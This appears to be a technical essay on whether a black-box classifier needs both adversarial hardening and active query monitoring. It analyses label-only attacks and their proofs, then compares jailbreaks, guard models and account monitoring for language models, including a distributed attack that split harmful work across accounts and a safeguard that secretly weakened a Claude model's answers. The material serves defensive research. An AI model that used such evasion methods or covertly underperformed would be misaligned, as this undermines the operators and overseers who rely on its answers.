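# Combining model hardening with active defences against black-box attackers

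## The attacker, the two defences and the claim

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "dog" or "truck", emails into spam or not spam, and files into harmless or malicious. Companies often keep classifiers on their own servers and let customers send inputs and get answers back. Image-labelling services such as Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision work this way, as does an email provider's spam filter, whose users learn only which folder a message landed in. Someone who tries to fool such a model is a black-box attacker, who can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's code or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

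Operators can resist attacks in two broad ways. Model hardening changes the model itself, usually by training, so that fewer inputs fool it. An active defence leaves the model as it is and changes the system's response when a query looks like part of an attack. Some researchers claim that a service open to black-box attackers needs both. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the attacker can do and on what "needs" means.

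### An attacker who sees only answers

The attacker wants an adversarial example, an input that differs slightly from an ordinary one but gets a different label. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, write this as two conditions. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the ordinary input and $x'$ the altered one, then

$$d(x, x') < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

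where $d$ measures distance and $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person still sees the dog, and the model's new answer is simply wrong.

The choice of $d$ affects which changes count as small. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one of those numbers. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Shifting every number by 0.05 produces a change of 0.05 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 2.8 in $\ell_2$. Turning one black pixel white produces a change of 1 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 1.7 in $\ell_2$. The first change is smaller in $\ell_\infty$ but larger in $\ell_2$, so a claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the norm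 and $\varepsilon$. Neither norm matches human judgement very well. Chen and colleagues note that a slight rotation leaves a picture recognisable but moves it a long way in $\ell_2$.

The definition also requires the attack to start from a particular input. Without this requirement, any misclassified picture would count as a successful attack, and no defence could prevent that. Chen and colleagues point out that their own classifier, which is 92% accurate, gets about one in every 13 ordinary pictures wrong.

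The difficulty of the search depends on what the interface returns. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence in each class, from decision-based or label-only attacks, which use only the final decision. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, consider the label-only attack the most realistic threat. They add that an operator can weaken score-based attacks fairly easily by truncating the scores or adding noise to them.

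A typical label-only attack starts with an image that already has the label the attacker wants. To make a picture of a dog that the model labels "truck", the attacker begins with a real truck and moves it towards the dog in small steps, asking for a label at each one and keeping only the steps that still return "truck". The search follows the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes, until the picture looks like the dog. This takes many queries, nearly all of them close copies of one another. Lee and colleagues report that one adversarial example can take up to tens of thousands of queries, while NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, which leaves a defence less to detect. Because the number varies so much, results for any defence that relies on detecting the search need to state a query budget, the number of queries an attacker may make on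 one target.

Transfer attacks avoid most of this traffic. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, uses full access to it to build an adversarial example offline, and sends that example to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries. However, Lee and colleagues note that the substitute's training data must closely resemble the target's, and that a substitute for a complicated model takes substantial resources to build. Some attackers combine the two routes by querying the target to train the substitute.

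### Hardening the model

The best-known form of hardening is adversarial training, which trains the model on worst-case altered inputs within a set distance of real ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(x+\delta, \, y; \, \theta) \Big]$$

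The loss $L(x+\delta, y; \theta)$ measures how wrong the model with weights $\theta$ is on the input $x+\delta$, whose true label is $y$. The attacker may choose any change $\delta$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$, for instance any change of $\ell_\infty$ size at most $\varepsilon$, and the inner $\max$ means that the attacker chooses the most damaging one. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer $\min$ means that the trainer chooses the weights that make this average as small as possible; ordinary training does the same without the inner $\max$.

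No known method solves the inner problem exactly for a large neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left. To check whether this missed points with much higher loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random positions around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

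The formula offers a guarantee. If training brought the average worst-case loss close to zero, almost no change inside $\mathcal{S}$ would fool the model, whatever the attacker's method or number of queries. An active defence would then be unnecessary within that set. The 2017 models fell far short of this on CIFAR-10. The best one classified 46% of images correctly against the strongest attacks tested, which had full access to the weights, and 64% against weaker black-box and transfer attacks. The guarantee also covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, which excludes rotations and changes slightly larger than $\varepsilon$. NIST lists lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and heavy computation during training as drawbacks of hardening. Much the same applies to randomized smoothing, which returns the most likely answer over noisy copies of an input. It can prove that no $\ell_2$ change below a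 certain size alters that answer, but typically only for some inputs.

### Watching the traffic

An active defence needs a detector and a response. Chen and colleagues' detector uses a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers that changes little when the image is rotated or shifted, and it stores these lists for each account's recent queries. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to give a false positive rate (the share of harmless queries flagged) of 0.1% on the training images.

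The simplest response is rejection, an open refusal to answer. It denies the attacker one label but reveals that the detector fired, and with enough refusals the attacker can work out roughly where the threshold lies. Misdirection instead returns a deliberately wrong answer. Each step of a label-only search depends on the previous label, so a false one sends the search in the wrong direction, possibly without the attacker noticing. The drawback is that harmless users flagged by mistake also receive wrong answers without noticing.

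Anthropic faced a version of this trade-off in June 2026. Its language model Claude Fable 5 had a safeguard that made it less effective on some requests about building AI systems, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company said hidden ones could be narrower and quicker to ship. The same reasoning applies to false labels, though a weakened answer isn't quite a false label.

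Banning an account makes the attack more expensive, because the attacker has to open another. Chen and colleagues therefore measured their defence by the number of accounts an attacker would need for one adversarial example. An immediate ban also leaks information, since it reveals which query triggered detection. Delaying the ban reduces this leak. Suppose the service bans an account only when its query count reaches a power of two, and no account sends more than $2^{20}$ queries, about a million. A ban can then occur at only 21 moments, so its timing reveals at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits about the detector. But the delay gives the attacker extra queries before each ban, so the attack may need only half as many accounts.

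All this describes stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones. A stateless filter judges each input or exchange alone. The two fail on different attacks, so results for one are little guide to the other. For example, an attacker can transfer an adversarial example from another model without searching through queries to the target. A stateful detector then has no pattern to find, but a stateless filter could in principle catch the example. However, such filters have a poor record on images. NIST recounts that researchers bypassed ten of them in one study, and that later work showed that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them.

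One weakness of stateful detection is its reliance on linkage, the service's ability to tell that different queries or accounts belong to one actor. An attacker who spreads a search over many accounts leaves only part of it in each account's history. A detector called Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing every query's fingerprints with a database shared across all accounts, but this brings more innocent traffic into the comparison. Lee and colleagues give the example of successive frames from a security camera, which look a lot like an attack.

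### The same parts around a language model

Attackers of chatbots and AI agents usually want forbidden help rather than a wrong label. The counterpart of the adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's restrictions. There is no agreed $\varepsilon$ to limit how far a prompt may be changed. NIST mentions an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters, so the new prompt means the same as the original but shares almost no text with it. The defences still correspond fairly well to those for classifiers.

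| Defence | Around a classifier | Around a language model | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hardening | Adversarial training | Refusal training | The input itself |
| Stateless filter | Detector for single inputs | Guard model that checks prompts and answers | One input or exchange |
| Stateful detection | Search for similar queries | Account monitoring | Many exchanges, sometimes many accounts |

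Developers already deploy these defences together. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists refusal training, classifiers that block requests during a conversation, and later analysis of misuse patterns. It concedes that none is a perfect defence alone. OpenAI describes a similar mix for its Astra model. Both accounts describe a design but don't show how much each part contributes.

One reason for doubt is that the layers may miss the same attacks. NIST warns that guard models can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when both layers miss the same ones.

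Account monitoring is meant to catch attacks that no single conversation reveals. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a campaign against thirty victims in which the attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's coding agent. They built an attack of this type, spread over separate accounts. A standard monitor, which scores one conversation at a time, caught it about a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks. Their stateful monitor groups related conversations from different accounts as they arrive and passes suspicious groups to a language model, which judges each group as a whole. Chen and colleagues took the same approach with image queries, though those resembled one another in their pixels rather than their purpose.

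### Three readings of the claim

Chen and colleagues proposed combining the two defences in 2019. Their detector could not stop transfer attacks, so they put it in front of a model hardened with a variant of adversarial training that uses adversarial examples built on several other models. Each defence was meant to block attacks that the other missed. In work first released in 2023 and revised in 2025, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argued that a hardened model needs an active defence even against label-only queries without transfer. They also argued that an active defence is insufficient against an attacker who adapts to it.

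The claim can mean different things, which we can distinguish by comparing attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempted targets on which the attack reaches its goal within the query budget. We write it as $a_{00}$ for the bare model, $a_{10}$ with hardening only, $a_{01}$ with active defence only and $a_{11}$ with both. The comparison is fair only if the query budget and false positive rate stay fixed and the attacks are adaptive, meaning they are designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

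On the weak reading, each defence adds protection to the other, so $a_{11}$ is lower than both $a_{10}$ and $a_{01}$. This fails as a general rule if, in any setting, adding one defence to the other leaves the success rate unchanged or raises it. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) collects cases in which one defence undoes another. For example, adversarial training can suppress the hidden triggers that some owners plant in a model as a watermark. The paper also tests the rule of thumb that defences work together if they act at different stages, such as during training and after it. On eight combinations from earlier work, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The survey did not cover query monitoring, so these results are only a warning against assuming that hardening and monitoring are compatible just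 because one happens in training and the other at the interface.

The middle reading is that each defence is necessary and neither is sufficient. Sufficiency has to be judged against a standard, such as a tolerated success rate $\tau$. The reading then holds that $a_{10}$ and $a_{01}$ both stay above $\tau$, however good the individual defence is. One hardened model or one active defence that met the standard alone, against adaptive attackers using either route, would refute it. A model with the near-zero worst-case loss that Mądry and colleagues described would do so for the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. The reading also depends on the threat model, because the 2019 argument for hardening a service no longer applies if transfer attacks against it are impractical. Experiments on a handful of models can't establish that no sufficient defence exists, so a proof would be valuable. Even a proof would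 leave open whether the two defences together are sufficient, since $a_{11}$ may also be above $\tau$.

The strong reading is that each defence makes the other more valuable. One plausible mechanism is that hardening forces the attacker to send more queries, which gives the detector more chances to flag one. Suppose it flags each attack query independently with probability 0.001. An attack of 1,000 queries then goes unnoticed 37% of the time, and one of 3,000 queries only 5% of the time. But real attack queries are not independent, and an attacker who has learned to avoid the detector may send three times as many at little extra risk.

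Testing this reading requires all four success rates and a decision about how to compare them. If attacks succeeded on 100% of targets against the bare model, 60% with hardening, 50% with active defence and 20% with both, adding the active defence would remove 50 percentage points from the bare model's rate but only 40 from the hardened model's, which counts against the strong reading. In relative terms, however, it would reduce the bare model's rate by half and the hardened model's by two thirds, which supports that reading. An experiment that finds no larger effect on the hardened model by either measure would refute the strong reading for that attack and that pair of defences.

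## Mathematical arguments that a hardened model also needs an active defence

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-part mathematical argument for active defences. An attacker can search a frozen model that always answers truthfully (Proposition III.1). False answers make the search less effective (III.2). If the defence follows a fixed rule, the attacker can learn to evade it (III.3), so the defence does best if it also learns (Corollary III.4). A shorter workshop version, *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* (2024), presents the same statements as three claims and a postulate. These labels are more accurate because each proof has a gap.

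### How HopSkipJump searches

The proof is about HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019). The attack repeats three stages: a binary search, a direction estimate and a step. In the earlier example, the attacker starts with a picture of a truck and wants a picture of a dog that the model labels "truck".

The attacker first asks about the picture halfway between the two. If the answer is "truck", that picture replaces the truck as one end of the line; otherwise it replaces the dog. The two ends still have different labels, so the decision boundary crosses the line between them, and the gap has halved. After $n$ answers, a starting gap $g$ shrinks to $g/2^n$. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, the starting and original pictures were on average 20 apart in $\ell_2$. Since $20/2^{10} \approx 0.0195$ and $20/2^{11}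 \approx 0.0098$, the attacker needs eleven truthful answers to locate the boundary along that line to within 0.01. HopSkipJump's stopping rule is stricter and requires 18 answers on pictures of this size.

Suppose the boundary on this line lies at a distance of 1 from the dog in an ordinary model and 2.5 in a hardened one. The binary search takes eleven answers in both cases. Hardening forces the attacker to accept a larger change to the picture, but it doesn't make the boundary harder to find.

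The point where this line crosses the boundary is rarely the closest "truck" to the dog, because the boundary may come nearer elsewhere. To find out which way to move, the attacker tests random directions around the current boundary point $x_t$. Write $\phi(z) = +1$ if the service labels picture $z$ "truck" and $-1$ if it doesn't. The estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

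where $u_1, \dots, u_B$ are random directions of length 1 and $\delta$ is a small test distance. Directions that lead to "truck" count positively and the rest count negatively, so the average points into the truck region. For example, let the boundary be a vertical line in the plane with the truck region on its right, and test the directions at 30°, 150°, 210° and 330°. The answers are yes, no, no and yes, and the average is an arrow of length 0.87 pointing exactly right. The two "no" answers contribute as much as the two "yes" answers.

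The estimate is much rougher with thousands of dimensions. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect estimate. With the 100 queries that HopSkipJump uses in its first round, their formula gives about 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 picture. That is an angle of 82°, but it is still much better than a random direction, which would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

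In the third stage the attacker steps from $x_t$ in the estimated direction, deeper into the truck region, and then starts a new binary search towards the dog. In round $t$ the step is $1/\sqrt{t}$ times the current distance from the dog, and the attacker halves it until the model labels the new picture a "truck". Stepping away from the boundary eventually brings the attacker closer to the dog because the line from the new point to the dog crosses the boundary at a different place. For example, if the dog is 3 units from a flat boundary and the current point is 4 units along it, they are 5 units apart. With exact direction estimates, one round cuts this distance to 3.35 and the next to 3.11, while the minimum possible is 3. The gains stop when the line to the dog meets the boundary at a right angle.

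On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found that the median distance for a chosen target label fell to 2.53 after 1,000 queries, 0.41 after 5,000 and 0.21 after 20,000. An older random-walk method was still at 5.91 after 5,000. More recent attacks start from a better position. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes a starting direction from the frequency patterns of the original picture, without using any queries, and then refines it by flipping the signs of whole blocks of pixels. Its search differs from HopSkipJump's but depends on truthful labels in the same way.

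Some boundaries do take many queries to exploit. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who knows the task and the training method but not the training data. After $q$ yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering every possible input. Since $q$ answers distinguish at most $2^q$ cases, the attacker needs many queries if each plan works against only a tiny share of the models that training could have produced. If that share is at most one in a million, the attacker needs at least about 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke also studied a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. They proved on a simple two-dimensional task that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

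This result limits attackers who want a plan for all inputs, but HopSkipJump needs only the part of the boundary near one picture. Głuch and Urbanke also suspect that neural networks are far easier to exploit than nearest-neighbour classifiers. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether some form of hardening could make searches take many queries, but it gives no reason to think that adversarial training does so.

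### Does a truthful model always lose?

In Proposition III.1, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a service using an adversarially trained model needs two things to keep the expected distance of a HopSkipJump attacker's best result at $\varepsilon$ or more. It needs a rule for answering other than "return the highest-scoring class", and it needs context, such as a record of earlier queries, that lets it answer an attack query differently from an identical harmless one.

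The proof of the need for a different rule runs by contradiction:

1. HopSkipJump learns about the model only through yes-or-no answers.
2. If the service always returns the highest-scoring class, each answer correctly shows which side of the boundary the query is on.
3. With correct answers, the averaged direction approaches the true one as $\delta$ shrinks, and the search converges.
4. The search therefore ends within $\varepsilon$ of the original picture, which the defence was supposed to prevent.
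5. The model's scores can't change without retraining, so the service must change the rule that turns scores into an answer.

The assumption that the model stays frozen during an attack is reasonable, because no operator retrains and validates a model within minutes. In 2019 Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, which would let an attacker send 25,000 queries in 14 minutes.

The argument fails at step 4, because a search can converge to a point that is too far away to be useful. Suppose hardening has pushed the closest input that the model labels "truck" out to a distance of 4, and the largest change that counts as a success is 3, the threshold in the paper's own experiments. HopSkipJump then converges to a point at distance 4, and the attack fails even though the model returned its true output for every query. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with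 the label the attacker wants. No search can find an input with that label closer than $r(x)$. If $r(x) > \varepsilon$ for every input, the model is secure without an active defence, as the near-zero worst-case loss in the adversarial training formula would imply.

A hardened model therefore needs an active defence only if the hardening is imperfect. Whether it is depends on the particular model, norm and threshold, and a convergence theorem cannot establish it. The workshop version hints at this when it says that convergence leads to near-perfect success "given typical values on perturbation imperceptibility". But Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had already reported an exception at the standard $\ell_\infty$ threshold of 0.3, where HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11% of targets against an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, even with 50,000 queries.

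The convergence in step 3 is also weaker than the proof requires. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved it for a search that follows the exact direction on a smooth boundary between two classes. The attack follows noisy estimates of that direction, and many neural networks have boundaries with kinks. The theorem also covers steps that shrink as $t^{-q}$ with $q$ strictly between ½ and 1, whereas the algorithm uses $q = ½$. These differences may matter little in practice. More seriously, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where small moves along the boundary bring no first-order gain. Such a point can be far from the best one, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright warn that a search starting from an arbitrary picture of the target class may get stuck in a bad local minimum. An imperfectly hardened model could therefore escape some attacks, although an attacker can always restart from another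 picture of a truck.

A proof of convergence also does not limit how many queries an attack may need. Liu and colleagues give a bound for an attacker who tries random patterns of plus and minus signs until one roughly matches the true direction. This attacker will eventually succeed, but by their bound needs about 15 trillion patterns for an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 picture. Practical attacks need far fewer queries, but Proposition III.1 does not imply that they succeed within 1,000 or 10,000, which researchers have instead measured in experiments.

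A smaller problem is that the proposition concerns expected distance, while an operator usually cares about the attack success rate. If half of all attacks end at a distance near zero and the rest at $3\varepsilon$, the average distance is about $1.5\varepsilon$, which looks safe even though half the attacks succeed.

### Can a service without memory answer differently?

The second half of the proof of III.1 concerns memory. An attacker and an honest customer may send the same picture. A perfect defence would mislead the attacker and answer the customer correctly, but a classifier without memory gives both the same label. The defence must therefore use something besides the picture, such as the history of queries.

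This argument assumes that the classifier is deterministic. A service that flips some answers at random can treat identical queries differently without storing anything, and it doesn't always return the highest-scoring class. This works surprisingly well against the original HopSkipJump. On handwritten digits, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that changing 5% of the answers at random more than tripled the attack's median distance. A single false answer can make a binary search miss the boundary. If the boundary is 1 from the dog and the first answer, at the halfway point of 10, is a false "not truck", the search discards the half of the line that contains the boundary and ends up at about 10.

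But the protection disappears once the attacker expects noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced the binary search with one that estimates the noise level and tolerates errors, and they used more direction-finding queries to compensate for false answers. With 5% of answers changed, their attack matched the distance that HopSkipJump had reached without noise. By their formula, flipping each yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ multiplies the queries needed for an equally good direction estimate by $1/(1-2p)^2$, which is only 23% more queries at 5%. Heavier noise forces the attacker to make more queries, up to a million at the highest levels they tested, but it also gives honest customers more wrong answers.

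Repeated queries also expose randomness. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a defence for services that return confidence scores, rejects a randomised version of its own method because an attacker who knows the method can send the same input until two different outputs appear.

So the proof is wrong about randomised services, but its conclusion mostly holds, because noise applied equally to everyone averages out. A better objection is that honest customers hardly ever send pictures like HopSkipJump's, most of which are blends of two photographs with a little random noise added. If a stateless filter could recognise such pictures, it could refuse them with little effect on honest customers. The thought experiment about identical queries rules out such a filter only if the service must never make a mistake with an honest customer. Operators accept some false positives, so for them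 the case for remembering past queries depends on how well stateless filters work.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest another departure that needs no memory, labelling inputs near the boundary "unknown". This would stop the attacker from querying the old boundary directly. However, the truck region still has an edge, now between "truck" and "unknown", and a binary search can find it as before. The attacker must make a larger change to reach it, so the extra label protects in much the same way as hardening and has the same weakness if the edge remains within $\varepsilon$.

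### How much do false answers help?

According to Proposition III.2, an attack that doesn't adapt will end further from the original when the service has an active defence. For HopSkipJump, the proof concerns the direction estimate. Let $\eta$ be the share of direction-finding queries that the defence detects and answers with "not truck". If it detects all of them, every $\phi$ in the averaging formula equals $-1$, and the estimate becomes minus the average of random directions. This average shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that the steps also shrink to zero and that the search stops early.

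The last step leaves out that HopSkipJump rescales its estimate to length 1 before moving, so a short estimate doesn't produce a short step. The attacker would take a full step in a meaningless direction. In the version that subtracts the average answer first, the estimate would be exactly zero and give no direction. Either way, the answers contain no information, so the conclusion holds when detection is complete.

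Real detectors miss some queries, and the proof says nothing about how quickly the attack deteriorates as $\eta$ rises. If the detector flags each direction-finding query independently with probability $\eta$, the estimate still points the right way on average. The false answers add noise, which the attacker can offset with more queries. For the version of HopSkipJump that subtracts the average answer, the required number grows by a factor of about

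$$\frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Detecting half of the queries triples the number an attacker needs to estimate a direction, and detecting 90% multiplies it by 19. An attacker with a large budget could make that many queries, though the detector would then have more queries to analyse. Detectors that catch queries in clusters could hinder the attacker more or less than this calculation suggests. The binary search is more sensitive to false answers. If each answer has a 10% chance of being false, only 31% of eleven-answer searches finish without an error, so the attacker needs an error-tolerant search like the one in *PopSkipJump*.

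A second proof of the proposition covers BAGS, an attack that walks randomly along the boundary. BAGS sets the size of its moves towards the original in proportion to 1.3 minus the share of recent queries that succeeded. The proof works only if the defence shortens these moves. But false answers of "not truck" reduce the share of successes that the attacker sees, which would make the moves longer under this formula. The defence probably still hurts the attack, since the attacker discards good pictures and longer moves overshoot more often, but showing this would require a different proof.

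### Can an attacker learn to beat any fixed defence?

Proposition III.3 turns to an attacker who adapts. The attacker has settings $\theta$, such as the test distance, the number of direction-finding queries and the step size. Further settings can control rotations or crops that disguise the similarity between queries. The settings determine a policy $\pi_\theta$, which gives the probability of each next query. The attacker runs many complete attacks, scores each one, and adjusts the settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the adjustment follows the policy gradient

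$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th attack, $r(\tau_i)$ its score and $J$ the expected score. The formula contains derivatives of the attacker's own policy, which the attacker knows, and none of the model or the defence. An attacker can therefore follow a gradient without seeing inside the service, as long as the defence keeps to the same rule while the attacker learns. This part of the argument is sound and important, since it means that secrecy alone doesn't protect the defence's settings.

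The proposition's score is flawed because it is the number of queries that the defence doesn't flag. An attacker who sends 1,000 unrelated holiday photographs would probably score close to 1,000 and never produce an adversarial example. Optimising this score teaches the attacker to look harmless, which is easiest to do by sending harmless queries. The workshop version avoids the problem by scoring each attack 1 for success and 0 for failure, but in practice an attacker who never succeeds at first gets only zeros and learns nothing. The scores in the full paper's experiments mostly reward progress towards the original picture, so the flaw is in the proposition rather than in the attacks the researchers built.

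The score also applies only if the attacker can see the flags. If the service uses misdirection, the attacker can't count the flags without another way to recognise false answers.

Even with a good score, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues go too far in saying that the process reaches the optimal evasive policy. Gradient ascent climbs until no small change improves the expected score, which at best guarantees a local optimum among the policies that the chosen settings can express. If no combination of step sizes and rotations evades a detector, the attacker has to invent a new technique, which the formula can't do. Learning also takes many queries. A thousand practice attacks of 1,000 queries each add up to a million queries, and unless the attacker can practise on a copy, they all go to a service that is looking for attacks.

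The proposition draws on the broader idea that a player with a fixed policy becomes exploitable, which isn't always true. An opponent can look for the best response to a fixed policy, but even that response may gain them nothing. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses at random with equal probabilities has a fixed policy, yet no opponent can gain an advantage. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, proved something similar for classifiers with two classes and a locally linear boundary. In their model, a standard gradient attack and a fixed randomised defence form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The theorem rules out the general principle that every fixed defence must lose, but it doesn't show that any particular stateful detector is safe, because the attacker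 in their model doesn't search by query.

### The defence's turn

Corollary III.4 applies the same reasoning to the defence. If the attacker's policy stays fixed, the defence can improve its own by policy gradient, with the number of flagged queries as its score. The corollary has the same gaps as III.3 and a counterpart to the problem with harmless queries, because a defence that flags everything gets the highest possible score. Such a defence would stop every attack but make the service useless. The experiments again used better scores, which penalised the defence for mishandling harmless queries.

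Once both sides can learn, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the contest as an Adversarial Markov Game. It has seven components:

| Component | In an attack on an image classifier |
|---|---|
| Players | The attacker and the defender, with harmless queries arriving as chance moves |
| State | The full situation, including stored queries and the attacker's best picture so far |
| Observations | The part each player can see: labels for the attacker, incoming queries for the defender |
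| Actions | Attack settings on one side, a truthful or false answer on the other |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each action is to lead to each new state |
| Rewards | Each player's score |
| Discount factor | How much less a later reward counts than an immediate one |

When one player's strategy in this game is fixed, the other faces a single-player decision problem under incomplete information, which standard reinforcement learning can tackle. Researchers can thus fix a defence, train the best attack they can against it, then fix that attack and train a new defence. A serious test of the new defence requires an attack trained against it, not just one trained against its predecessor.

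The framework does not guarantee where this alternation leads. The best response to the current attacker may work poorly against the next one, and the paper acknowledges that the usual convergence guarantees fail when both sides learn at once. It also calls the game zero-sum, which fits the scores in the propositions, since every query is either flagged or unflagged. In practice, the two sides' interests are not strictly opposed, because wrongly refusing an honest customer hurts the operator without helping the attacker. An operator may therefore prefer to let a few more attacks through in order to refuse fewer honest customers, and a model that counts only attack queries can't represent that choice.

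All four results are about attackers who search by query, so they do not cover transfer attacks. They also address only whether a hardened model needs an active defence, not whether a service with a good active defence still needs hardening. The main reason to think such a service does is still the threat of transfer attacks.

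## Mathematical limits on what detection can do

The arguments for active defences are based on the premise that a service can recognise attack queries. How well it can do so depends on whether its evidence is a single input, the similarity between queries or the identities behind them. Researchers have proved limits for each kind of evidence, under quite different assumptions.

### Judging one input at a time

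With a stateless filter that reliably recognised adversarial examples, a service would not need to record past queries. The filter would also stop transfer attacks, which stateful detection misses. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that building such a filter is about as hard as hardening the model.

The theorem treats the filter and the classifier behind it as one function, a detector, which either labels an input or rejects it. The detector is robust on a picture $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within $\varepsilon$. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

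Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects. Given an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for an input $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

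Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is bound to succeed, because the detector accepts $x$ and $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search may find some other input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

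so the detector's label for $x'$ is also correct. A detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ therefore yields a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, with at least the same accuracy. Error-correcting codes work in a similar way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is impractical. Trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture would mean checking $2^{3072}$ candidates. Nobody could run this classifier, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector. Tramèr is still sceptical because computing power doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but does worse on new images, which suggests a shortage of data. The construction needs no extra data, so a detector far better than the best classifiers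 would also be a surprising breakthrough in classification. This is a judgement about current methods and could be wrong.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, comparing each one's claimed accuracy with that of the best classifiers of the time at half the distance. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier better than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have at least 75% accuracy against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 2.9, while the best classifier managed 30% at 1.45. Sometimes the gap was small. For one detector the claim was 7%, and the best classifier had 5%. Most of the claims came from tests against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of these defences. Defences with proven guarantees fit the theorem much better. One certified classifier had 39% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 4/255, and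 a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. The detector also rejects unaltered pictures that lie close to the boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

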